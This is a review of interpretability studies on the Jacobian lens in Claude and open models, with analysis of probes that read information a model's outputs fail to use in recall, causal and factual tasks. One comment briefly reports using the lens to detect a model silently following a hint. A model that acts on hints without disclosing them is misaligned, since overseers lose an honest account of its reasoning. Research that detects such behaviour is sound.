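In one of these tests, Claude thinks of a sport and then names it. Just before the answer, the lens reads "Soccer". To replace it with "Rugby", Gurnee and colleagues put the two lens vectors in the columns of a matrix V and computed

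c = V⁺ h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of V, c contains the strengths of the two concepts in h, and σ exchanges them. If the lens vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the vector (3, 0.5, 7) becomes (0.5, 3, 7). The two strengths change places and everything else stays the same. After this swap, Claude answered "Rugby".

A direction chosen for its effect on a word would be expected to make the model say that word, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether other directions that represent the same concept would work as well. They recorded the residual stream just before Claude's answer to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They approximated the result as a sum of 16 lens vectors with no negative weights. The limit is necessary because there are more lens vectors than dimensions, and an unrestricted sum could reproduce any vector.

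This lens-readable part had a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. Gurnee and colleagues scaled every change to the same size and counted how often the new concept reached Claude's top five outputs:

| What they swapped | Share of the concept's variance | New concept in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | not applicable | 88% |
| Lens-readable part | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |
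| Remainder, with lens strengths clamped | about 93% | 0% |

The comparison scales both parts to the same length. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so the scaling enlarges it nearly four times as much as it enlarges the remainder. The result shows that the lens-readable direction has a much greater effect for its length, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its natural size.

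The last row controls for an indirect route. Swapping the remainder might lead later layers to compute the new concept and write it along the lens vectors, which would then produce the answer. To block this route, Gurnee and colleagues first recorded the strengths of the relevant lens vectors in an unmodified run. They then swapped the remainder while holding those strengths at the recorded values at every position and layer. Under these conditions, the swap had no effect.

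This control is weaker evidence when the answer is the concept's own name. In the last layers, lens vectors nearly match the rows of the unembedding, so holding the strength of "Rugby" fixed there nearly fixes its logit. The word could then hardly become more probable, whatever mechanism was promoting it.

Questions with an unspoken intermediate step avoid this difficulty. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the spider. Swapping the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fit the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

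For 90 such questions, Gurnee and colleagues also built a probe for each intermediate from differences between average vectors, without using the lens, and split it as before. Swapping the lens-readable part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they clamped words for the intermediate, such as "spider", and left the answer "6" free to change. This is better evidence than the sports test that Claude's later layers read the concept from the lens vectors, although the remainder clearly matters more here.

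The "spider" vector might still have worked because it contains a little of "8". If so, swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer directly should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that Claude used the animal before it computed the number of legs.

### A concept that waits for a question

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to report anything it detected. They added the lens vector for a word such as "lightning" to the residual stream throughout the user's message. In most trials, Claude named the planted word when it had to say what the thought was, but the addition did not make it say the word earlier in the reply.

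The next-token distributions at those earlier positions would have shown almost no sign of a vector that determined a later word. Anthropic describes the lens as a way to find what Claude "could talk about, if asked".

Holding information in case a question calls for it is different from storing it for later text that will need it. The ratio Q in the Othello section compares an erasure's effect on the next token with its effect on later tokens of the same text. If that text contains no question about the planted thought, the erasure may change nothing at any position, leaving both parts of the ratio close to zero. An experimenter has to add such a question to find out whether the model can use the information.

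A version of the effect also occurred naturally. When Gurnee and colleagues planted no vector but made Claude's reply begin by claiming to have detected a thought, the thought Claude was most likely to name was "elephant". The lens already showed "elephant" at a comma in the user's message.

Attention has to carry the word from the message to the reply. Gurnee and colleagues looked for attention heads (the units that copy information between positions) that pass on lens vectors strongly and without mixing them up. Switching off the top 1% of heads by this measure reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. On ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the most probable next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

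### Properties that Claude uses without naming

So far, the lens has shown concepts missing from the output, but the output can also reflect a concept that the lens does not show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective and asked it to predict that word. It answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens at any point in the passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. Similarly, Claude correctly continued a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing in the lens. The word appeared only when Claude was asked when the events took place.

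An ordinary probe can read such a property when the lens can't. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for tense, part of speech, capitalisation and programming language, and removed from each probe whatever the lens could read. A past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. When Claude instead read a present-tense sentence with an instruction to imagine it in the past tense, "past" rose in the lens's ranking and the probe's reading barely moved.

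The lens vectors might represent tense through many past-tense verbs, so the absence of the word "past" doesn't prove that they contain nothing about tense. Interventions give firmer evidence. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the question about it. Claude then said that the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author in its language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it went on in Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence they had inserted. "Spanish" appeared in the lens readout about equally often in all of these tasks. The same pattern held across eight passages.

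Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on the lens, describes this as two routes for using one fact and says the swap disrupts only one. The other route may simply be attention to the passage's Spanish words, which the swap left unchanged, so Claude could still continue in Spanish. This is the two-copy problem from the BERT experiments, and the null result applies only to the copy that the experimenters changed.

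Line length provides a case where the lens shows nothing at all. To break lines in the right place, Claude has to keep track of how long they are. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage with lines of similar length and three different tasks, then repeated each one while replacing the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties:

| Task | Numbers in the lens | Normal result | After the swap |
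|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text with suitable line breaks | none | breaks at about the right column | no change |
| State the line length | at 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | at more than 20 positions | F | S |

In the first row, the swap didn't move the line breaks. This is expected if both concepts have a strength near zero, because σ(c) − c is then also near zero and the swap hardly changes the vector. It is more informative that Claude broke the lines correctly while the lens vectors for the numbers were inactive. Across eleven passages, Claude seems to have kept the count in a form the lens doesn't read and to have expressed it as a number only when the task required one.

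### Removing the strongest lens vectors

These interventions each target one concept, so Gurnee and colleagues ran a broader test in which they removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They kept the vector for any token among the model's ten most probable outputs, to avoid simply deleting the answer. Even when the range was wide, scores for sentiment, grammatical acceptability and multiple-choice knowledge questions stayed close to normal. But accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when Claude could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

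This ablation tests general dependence on the lens vectors more than dependence on any one feature. The model might still perform a task after the ablation because it doesn't need the lens vectors for that task, or because removing ten of them is too few to remove the relevant information. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 lens vectors are active at a typical position in the middle layers, and that together they never account for more than 10% of the variance.

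The lens gives meaningful readings only from about layer 38 to layer 92. Before layer 38, the information may be absent or the lens may fail to read it. In an experiment that did not use the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the input embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the residual stream moved gradually from one country to the other as they changed the mixture. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. This makes the boundary less likely to be an artefact of the lens, but Gurnee and colleagues accept that earlier layers could still hold concepts in a form that the lens misses.

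### What a lens built from outputs leaves out

The lens is defined by average effects on output, so it selects for concepts that the model can put into words. That its vectors affect what Claude says is partly a result of this definition, so the 88% success rate of pure lens vectors is weak evidence on its own. The comparison with the remainder is more useful, but it still measures an effect on the concept's own name. This objection applies less to the spider experiment, where the swap changes a number that neither lens vector names.

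Averaging also hides some features. Suppose a feature raises a word's logit by 1 in half of all texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The model uses the feature every time, but its average effect is zero, so the lens can't show it. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) derive a related bias towards "coherent" features, which behave like the directions along which a small disturbance grows most in a dynamical system. When they changed how coherent a task's features were, the lens's response changed as they had predicted. They argue that this bias explains the earlier results with the lens, and they take no position on whether the features form a workspace.

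A word in the lens may also be part of an ordinary prediction of upcoming text. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) describes the lens as an expectation over future outputs and divides it into short-range predictions and a sparse set of concepts. A modified lens based on this analysis was better at recovering correct intermediate concepts. Short-range prediction is unlikely to explain "orange" in the copying task, since the sentence is about a painting, but it is harder to rule out when the word fits the text.

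The lens also has only one vector per token, so a concept whose name takes several tokens appears as a fragment, such as "phot" for photosynthesis. Gurnee and colleagues could not change an answer about Tchaikovsky into one about Beethoven by swapping the vectors for the first tokens of the two names. They succeeded when they used vectors built from the average residual stream at the end of passages that led up to each full name. The first attempt failed even though Claude evidently represented both composers, so a word's absence from the lens's output is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

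### Replications on open models

Nanda and two junior researchers built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from only 25 texts. Gurnee and colleagues had found that a lens built from as few as ten texts beat the other two lenses. In the replication, which appears in the external commentary, swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and instructions to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The tests with other languages and misspelt words also replicated. The poetry and arithmetic tests did not, which Nanda thinks could be due to errors in the replication or to the model being weaker.

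The results for questions with an intermediate step are the most troubling. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate, so the team could not show that the model used the intermediate first. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. Suppose the vector for Paris is roughly the vector for France plus a direction for "capital city". A model that has worked out "French" and "capital city" separately can add the two and get Paris without taking a second step. Replacing France with China would still change that model's answer to Beijing.

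Zahedi and colleagues' swap of Texas for other states in Gemma is more encouraging, though the same alternative explanation might apply to it.

The failure on poetry matters because Gurnee and colleagues' example is unusually strong evidence of planning. Claude completed a couplet with "the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light" in the lens, Claude wrote "the morning light", so changing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for this kind of preparation in Qwen-3 models and found little of it. A single couplet from a much larger model isn't enough to show that language models generally prepare for a rhyme this way.

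*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a forum post by a self-described beginner, reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. Each lens was scored by how highly it ranked the model's own next token. Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worst at this in Claude, so the result contradicts them less than the title suggests. The post's second test is a more serious challenge, because the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, even though its definition includes effects on later outputs. But neither test involved a known intermediate concept, and the logit lens works unusually well in GPT-2.

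Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there, and he recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. In a comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), the forum version of Nanda's commentary, a reader reported testing the lens on Qwen2.5-7B, using it to detect when the model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new examples, while a simple classifier based on the words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance for calling the lens better.

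## Recalling a value from a long prompt, where a probe is right and the model is wrong

In a recall question, the prompt states a value, a stretch of irrelevant text follows, and the model has to repeat the value. The next token should therefore be what the probe reads, unlike when Claude copied a sentence about a painting and the correct next token had nothing to do with citrus fruits. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that probes could locate the crucial information in a long prompt even when the model's answer failed to use it, which they called "know but don't tell". Karim, Sheaib and colleagues tried to quantify this in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*.

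A typical prompt in the main task sets KEY1 to "apple" and, after some filler, sets KEY2 to "banana". After more filler, it asks for KEY1 and ends with an opening bracket, so the next token should be "apple". In a harder task, a single key receives three values in turn and the model has to give the first. The filler repeats the competing value twelve times. With 128 tokens of filler, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B answered the main task correctly 99.9% of the time. Accuracy fell to 10.7% with 256 tokens and 0.3% with 512.

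### Giving no candidate and giving the wrong one

Karim and colleagues score each answer against about 50 candidate words, which are the right value, its competitor and 48 others. They compute two margins from the logits:

gate gap = highest logit of any candidate − highest logit of any other token

value gap = logit of the right value − highest logit of any wrong candidate

Suppose the logits are 5 for "apple", 7 for "banana" and 6 for a line break. The gate gap is +1 and the value gap is −2, so the model answers "banana", which is a binding error. If the line break had a logit of 8, the gate gap would be −1 and the model would start a new line instead of answering, which is a gating error.

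For Qwen2.5-3B with 256 tokens of filler, 65% of errors were binding errors, and they were also the majority in the hard settings for Llama and Gemma models. The split depends heavily on the filler, and binding errors dominate mainly with the filler that the experimenters designed to cause them. When the filler repeated one unrelated token, binding errors made up 21% of errors at 256 tokens and none at 1,024. In a variant with one key, where the competitor appeared only in the filler, 99% of errors at 256 tokens were gating errors, and the right value still outranked every other candidate on 91% of those trials.

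### Available and used information

Let V be the right value, H the final-layer vector at the position of the answer, and Y the candidate with the highest logit. Karim and colleagues define

available information = I(V;H)

used information = I(V;Y)

routing efficiency = I(V;Y) / I(V;H)

The model computes Y from H, so Y can't contain more information about V than H does, and the ratio lies between 0 and 1. The paper interprets a low ratio as the model failing to route information about V to the output.

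They estimate the used information from the error rate ε. If M candidates are equally likely, Fano's inequality gives

I(V;Y) ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1)

where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε). The first term is the uncertainty about V before anyone sees the answer. The second is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right, and the third allows for the M − 1 alternatives that remain when it is wrong.

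In the run used for probing, with 256 tokens of filler, the right value outranked the other candidates on 25.5% of trials. With M = 50 and ε = 0.745, the bound is

3.91 − 0.57 − 2.90 = 0.44 nats

which the paper gives as 0.45. A linear probe on the final layer was right on 73.9% of the binding errors. The same formula with ε = 0.261 gives

3.91 − 0.57 − 1.02 = 2.32 nats

The ratio of these two figures does not show that the model uses about a fifth of the information it has. The first figure covers all trials and the second only binding errors. Fano's inequality also requires V to be uniform, which may not hold among errors. Karim and colleagues therefore call the second figure a proxy.

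The first is only a lower bound, and it can be very loose. Suppose a model always answered with the word after the correct one in an alphabetical list of the candidates. It would never be correct, so the bound would be 0.02 nats. But anyone who knew the pattern could recover V from every answer, so the used information would be the full 3.91 nats.

A more basic problem is that the denominator, I(V;H), may be constant. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard transformer almost surely gives different prompts different vectors at the last token. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, but they also found no two prompts with the same vector in billions of comparisons across six models. If the vector determines the prompt and the prompt determines the value, then I(V;H) is always ln 50, however badly the model recalls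 values, and the ratio measures only how informative the answers are. Pimentel and colleagues had made a similar argument about BERT in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* and concluded that the field needed a definition of how easily information can be extracted. A linear probe's accuracy is one measure of that, but it depends on the probe and its training data.

### What counts as chance

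The full set of probe results for Qwen2.5-3B is less one-sided than the 74% suggests. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the score of someone who knows which values the prompt assigns and picks one at random:

| Task | Filler tokens | Model, among candidates | Probe on binding errors, middle layer | Probe on binding errors, final layer | Random pick from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
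| Two keys | 256 | 25.5 | 8.3 | 73.9 | 50 |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 39.0 | 50 |
| First of three values | 256 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 35.4 | 33 |
| First of three values | 512 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33 |

Karim and colleagues compare the probe with a chance level of 2%, or one candidate in 50. Every final-layer result is impressive by that standard, but only the first is clearly impressive when compared with a random pick from the prompt.

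Knowing that the two values are "apple" and "banana" narrows 50 candidates to two, which gives ln 50 − ln 2 = 3.22 nats of information. Knowing which of them belongs to KEY1 gives only another 0.69 nats. Most of the information is therefore about which words the prompt contains, and a vector could hold all of that without linking either word to its key.

Neither chance level is a perfect standard. The probe was trained on about 400 trials, or eight for each candidate, so it may not have reliably identified even the words in the prompt. A score of 39% therefore doesn't rule out that the vector links the value to its key. The right value always came first and appeared once, while the competitor appeared repeatedly, so a probe could score 74% by detecting which word was rarer, without using any such link.

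Testing the probe only on the model's errors also favours the probe, since the model scores zero on those trials by definition. Imagine 100 trials on which a model and a probe are each right 60 times, independently of each other:

| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 36 | 24 |
| Model wrong | 24 | 16 |

The probe and the model are equally accurate, with 40 errors each, and each is right on 24 of the other's errors. The probe's correct answers where the model is wrong therefore don't by themselves show hidden knowledge.

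This kind of selection can't explain the whole gap in Qwen2.5-3B. Binding errors made up about 51% of the trials in that run, so a probe that is right on 74% of them is right on at least 38% of all trials, compared with 20% for the model's top token.

With only two values, if the model is about to answer "banana" and that is wrong, the right answer is almost certainly "apple". The final-layer vector determines the model's answer, so a probe could also learn to read that answer and predict the other word.

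### Wrong answers with informative logits

If a probe reads the right value from the final-layer vector but the model outputs a wrong one, the information about the right value must either have little effect on the logits or raise the right value's logit too little for the model to output it. A later layer can't have failed to pick up the information, because only the normalisation and the unembedding come after that vector.

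Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show with a small example why a probe on error trials can't tell these apart. Let V be 0 or 1, equally often, and let the final vector contain V itself. The model gives answer 0 a logit of 0 and answer 1 a logit of V − 2:

| V | Logit of answer 0 | Logit of answer 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
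| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0, so its used information and routing efficiency are both zero. A probe of the vector gives the right value whenever the model is wrong. The second logit also gives V exactly, so the information has reached the output scores, but a fixed bias toward 0 outweighs it.

The remedy is to train a second decoder on the logits and compare it with the probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B, using prompts that contained six values. On 193 of the model's errors, the decoder of the final vector was right 14.0% of the time and the decoder of the logits 18.1%, with no detectable difference in their log loss. A random pick from the six values would be right 16.7% of the time, so neither decoder worked well and the test could easily have missed a real loss of information. In another task, six models had to track a variable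 through Python programs, and the probe did not beat the logits for any model. The value the probe recovered was the model's second choice between 29% and 41% of the time.

Karim and colleagues report no such comparison. Their value gap averaged −1.81 for Qwen2.5-3B on the main task with 256 tokens of filler, so the leading wrong candidate was roughly six times as probable as the right one. The right value may therefore often have been a runner-up in the next-token distribution.

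### Patching the last layers and restating the value

To locate the failure, Karim and colleagues made pairs of prompts with the same keys and values but different filler. The model answered correctly when the filler was random and incorrectly when it repeated the competitor. They then copied the output of one attention or MLP layer from the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of the right value's lost margin over the competitor this restored.

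In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, copying the attention output of layer 33 restored 18% of the margin. In Llama and Gemma models, the best attention layers restored 19% to 36%. Copying the MLP output of Qwen's last layer had the opposite effect, at −20%. The paper concludes that late attention layers restore the right binding and late MLPs corrupt it.

The experiment patched only the last eight layers, so it can't show that the failure is specific to late layers. Some attention layer was also bound to matter, because the two prompts differ only in their filler and only attention can carry information from the filler to the position of the answer.

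The negative MLP scores are harder to reconcile with their conclusion. The score of −20% in the last layer means that the successful run's MLP output favoured the right value less than the failed run's output it replaced. Late layers seem to make the right answer less likely in some tasks, such as counting letters, but these scores don't show that late layers caused the errors here.

With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got 0 of 400 prompts right on the main task. When the prompt repeated the assignment every 128 tokens, the model got 399 right. On the harder task, the same repetition raised accuracy from 0% to 76%.

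This shows that the model can answer such questions when the value is close by, but it can't show that the value was already present in the vector that produced a wrong answer. The model could simply have copied the nearest repetition. The theory in the paper even implies as much, because it holds that information fades with distance and that restating the value increases the available information. (That part of the theory assumes a chain in which each step passes on a limited share of what it received. This suits a recurrent network better than a transformer, where attention can read the original line directly.)

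The probes also stopped at 512 tokens, where their accuracy had already fallen to 39%, so there is no measurement of what the vector contained at 1,024. Karim and colleagues describe two controls, inserting an irrelevant line and restating the competitor's value, but they don't report results for either. These controls could show that the content of the repeated line matters, but not what information the model had before the line appeared.

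### Recall experiments with better controls

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) avoids several of these problems. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words, adds 64 random tokens and asks about one noun. The pairs are new every time, so the model can't have learned them in training, and each is equally likely to be asked about. The probe's baseline is 12.5%, the score expected from picking at random among the eight action words in the prompt.

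In the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, the probe beat this baseline on error trials by an average of 19.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10.1 to 29.6. This is solid evidence of a gap, but the gap is much smaller than the earlier one between 74% and 2%. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored only 21.8% on errors. That doesn't contradict the 74%, because the tasks differ, but it suggests that the two-value design accounts for much of the higher score.

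They also kept the eight pairs fixed and asked about each noun in turn. A probe that read only which words were present, or which came last, would be right one time in eight. The actual probe did 37.1 points better on average, so its output depended on which noun was asked about. But this test included trials the model answered correctly, so it doesn't show how well the probe tracked the question when the model was wrong.

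In a third experiment, Ravulapalli and colleagues steered the model away from the word it was about to give and towards the word that the probe read, without using the correct answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 points on average and from 32% to 75% in Pythia-1.4B. Random directions of the same length corrected far fewer errors. The vectors evidently contained enough information to improve the answers, although the probe determined which word to steer towards. The experiment doesn't identify which step of the model's normal computation goes wrong.

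In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested models on dialogues in which a user revises a preference, such as changing a learning style from "visual" to "reading", and later asks for the current one. The models often gave the old value, but the researchers found a way to correct the answers without restating anything. On those errors, a final-layer probe assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. With shuffled labels, it assigned 3.2% to 6.4%. Neither this control nor the 2% chance level accounts for a probe that can detect which values the dialogue mentions.

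They then intervened on selected attention heads at the last position, adding a constant to the attention scores of tokens that stated the current value and subtracting it from the scores of tokens that stated old values. This corrected 678 of 711 old-value errors in Qwen2.5-3B without changing the prompt.

The model could therefore still retrieve the current value from the dialogue, which restating it could not have shown. But the experimenters used a parser to choose which tokens to favour, and the change brought information from those tokens to the last position, so it doesn't show that the last position's vector already contained the value. A value can be present at an earlier position, where attention could retrieve it, or at the position that produces the answer, and the remedy depends on which.

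Guo and colleagues explain the errors as competition for attention. They use a one-layer model that copies each value with a probability equal to its share of attention. Their account also fits the "apple" and "banana" prompts. If a head attended equally to every mention, a single mention of "apple" alongside thirteen of "banana" would receive about 7% of the attention, even though nothing had erased it.

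Newer models handle simple versions of the task but still make errors on more complex histories. GPT-5 and Gemini were right on all 36 prompts in which 256 old values preceded the current one. On logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although both got all 40 right when the prompt stated the current state directly. Guo and colleagues could not probe these closed models, so the errors may have a different cause.

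### Causal direction and yes/no answers

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang look for the same kind of gap in questions about cause and effect. They use short stories from the CLADDER benchmark, some of which contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They pair each question "Does X cause Y?" with "Does Y cause X?", so that the right answer reverses while the wording hardly changes. They train the probe only on stories that agree with common sense and test it on 80 prompts that don't.

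The probe was at least 96.9% accurate in every model, including Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' yes/no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

To test whether the models use what the probe reads, Ding and Zhang took the differences between the vectors of paired questions and extracted the main direction along which they varied. As a sham control, they repeated the procedure on stories about invented words. As a random control, they drew directions at random. They then erased each direction from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how far apart the next-token distributions of the two paired questions remained, using 30 pairs:

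| What they erased | Change in the divergence between paired questions |
|---|---|
| Main direction | −96.3% |
| Sham direction | −31.7% |
| Random direction | +0.7% |
| All linear information about the label (LEACE) | −21.6% |

The first result is largely expected. They built the direction from the differences between paired vectors and erased it just before the unembedding, so the outputs had to become more alike. The result also means that the direction affected the next-token distribution, even if it seldom changed the verdict. LEACE had a much smaller effect, so much of what the direction contributed may have been something other than the answer.

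We can learn little about the gap from two further interventions. Replacing only the strength of the direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points, but the test was too small to detect changes smaller than about ten points. Copying the whole last-layer vector from a correctly answered commonsense question corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers, compared with 13 for a vector from a random question. But the last-layer vector determines the output, so the copy just reproduces the other question's answer and can't show what the original vector contained.

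Ding and Zhang's own figures cast doubt on their claim that common sense caused the wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right on only 53.7% of the stories that agree with common sense, where relying on it should have given the right answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B answered "Yes" to all 80 test prompts, which looks like the fixed preference in the two-logit example.

The form of the question also affects accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 26.3% of the time when asked whether X causes Y, and 98.8% when asked to choose between "X causes Y" and "Y causes X". The correct choice was apparently always option A, which could have inflated the second figure. But a general preference for A can't fully explain that figure, because the model chose A only 37.5% of the time when the options were "Yes, X causes Y" and "No, X does not cause Y".

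The probe's accuracy may also depend partly on the format of the question, which Ding and Zhang acknowledge partly overlaps with the label the probe learned. Probes trained on one wording averaged only 67.2% accuracy when tested on others. Ding and Zhang therefore base their claim about the probe on a stricter set of 144 items, which separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's own yes/no answers were both correct on all 144.

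## Factual questions and how much of the output is counted

In the recall experiments, the answer was in the prompt. A question such as "Who is the author of this book?" gives the model no answer to copy, so any information it has about the answer must come from training. Whether the model has more information than its output shows depends on what we count as output, which could be the single most probable answer, a thousand sampled answers, the probabilities of particular answers, or the full list of logits.

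### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge so that a probe and the output can compete on the same scale. They collect right and wrong answers to a question and form every pair of one right and one wrong answer. A scoring method gives each answer a number, and

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

Random scores give a K of about 0.5, and a K of 1 counts as perfect knowledge. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internal vectors gives a higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities, by more than chance would explain.

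The study tried three output scores. The first is the answer's probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The second adjusts this product for the answer's length. The third, called P(True), is the probability that the model outputs that a proposed answer is correct when asked about it alongside the question. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the vector that the model computes after processing the question and the proposed answer.

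One of the questions for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The scores were:

| Candidate | Right? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
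| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight right-wrong pairs, and the probe scores the right answer higher in all eight. Its highest score is only 0.465, so if we read the scores as probabilities, they give every candidate a less than even chance of being right. This doesn't affect K, which depends only on the order of the scores.

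### Comparing the probe with the output

Gekhman and colleagues ran the full test on versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions, using about 1,700 questions. The questions were about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because such questions have a single answer that is hard to guess. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the reference answer by hand when it was missing, which happened for 64% of questions. Another language model judged which answers were right, and it was more than 99% accurate when checked against 1,080 hand-labelled answers.

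The probe had the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best output score (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

P(True) was the best output score every time, so the gap between the probe and the answer's probability was even larger than the gap between the probe and P(True). That larger gap is partly due to how the candidates were chosen. Sampling favours wrong answers to which the model assigns high probability, while the reference answer was added by hand only when the model had failed to produce it, so P(True) is the fairer comparison.

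The advantage nearly disappears if we only count the top answer. Gekhman and colleagues also measured how often each method chose a right answer, in per cent:

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most probable of the sampled answers | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe's favourite among the samples | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
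| Probe's favourite, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Choosing among the sampled answers by the probe instead of by probability gains 1.4 points on average. Gemma has the largest gap in K but gains the least, at 0.5 points. This can happen because a probe can order many pairs better without often changing which answer comes first. The last row shows that the samples contained a right answer for 44% of questions, so the probe often failed to pick a right answer when there was one, though some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses.

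### Right answers that never appear

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced a right answer, but the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate. That share fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only the questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01.

Getting no right answer in 1,000 samples implies that right answers have a very low total probability. If that total were 0.3%, 1,000 samples would include no right answer only about 5% of the time, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. In most of these cases the total is probably below 0.3%.

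The probe is unlikely to have succeeded by luck. It ranked the reference answer first in about one in six of the questions where sampling had failed (9% out of 56%). The judge labelled about 315,000 answers to the spouse questions, or more than 200 per question, and a random ranking of 200 candidates would put the right one first one time in 200.

It is harder to rule out that the probe responded to the form of the reference answer. That answer was the only candidate that came from a database rather than the model, and it may have differed in style, for instance by giving a fuller name. Adding a wrong name from the same database to each list would test this.

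### Checking an answer and producing one

A probe that scores a proposed answer has an easier task than a model that has to produce one. When the probe reads the vector, the words "Volvo Buses" are already in the input. The model might have learned to connect Volvo Buses with the B58 without being able to recall Volvo Buses when given the B58. The probe would then succeed even though the vector that produces the first word of the answer contained nothing about the right company.

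Gekhman and colleagues can partly answer this objection because P(True) also gives the model a proposed answer to check, and the probe still did better in every setting. The difference between checking an answer and producing one therefore can't account for the 40% gap. It probably does account for much of the probe's remaining lead over the answer's probability, especially in Llama, where P(True) came closest to the probe. The comparison used one wording of the checking question, and a better one might narrow the gap between P(True) and the probe.

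The probe also had the advantage of training on labeled answers, one right and one wrong for each of 2,000 questions, whereas the output scores had no training. To keep the labels from supplying the facts, Gekhman and colleagues removed any training question that also appeared in the test. They also made sure that if a test question asked who someone's spouse was, no training question asked about the same marriage from the other spouse's side. Halving the number of training questions hardly changed the probe's performance, which suggests that the labels mainly helped it locate information already in the vector.

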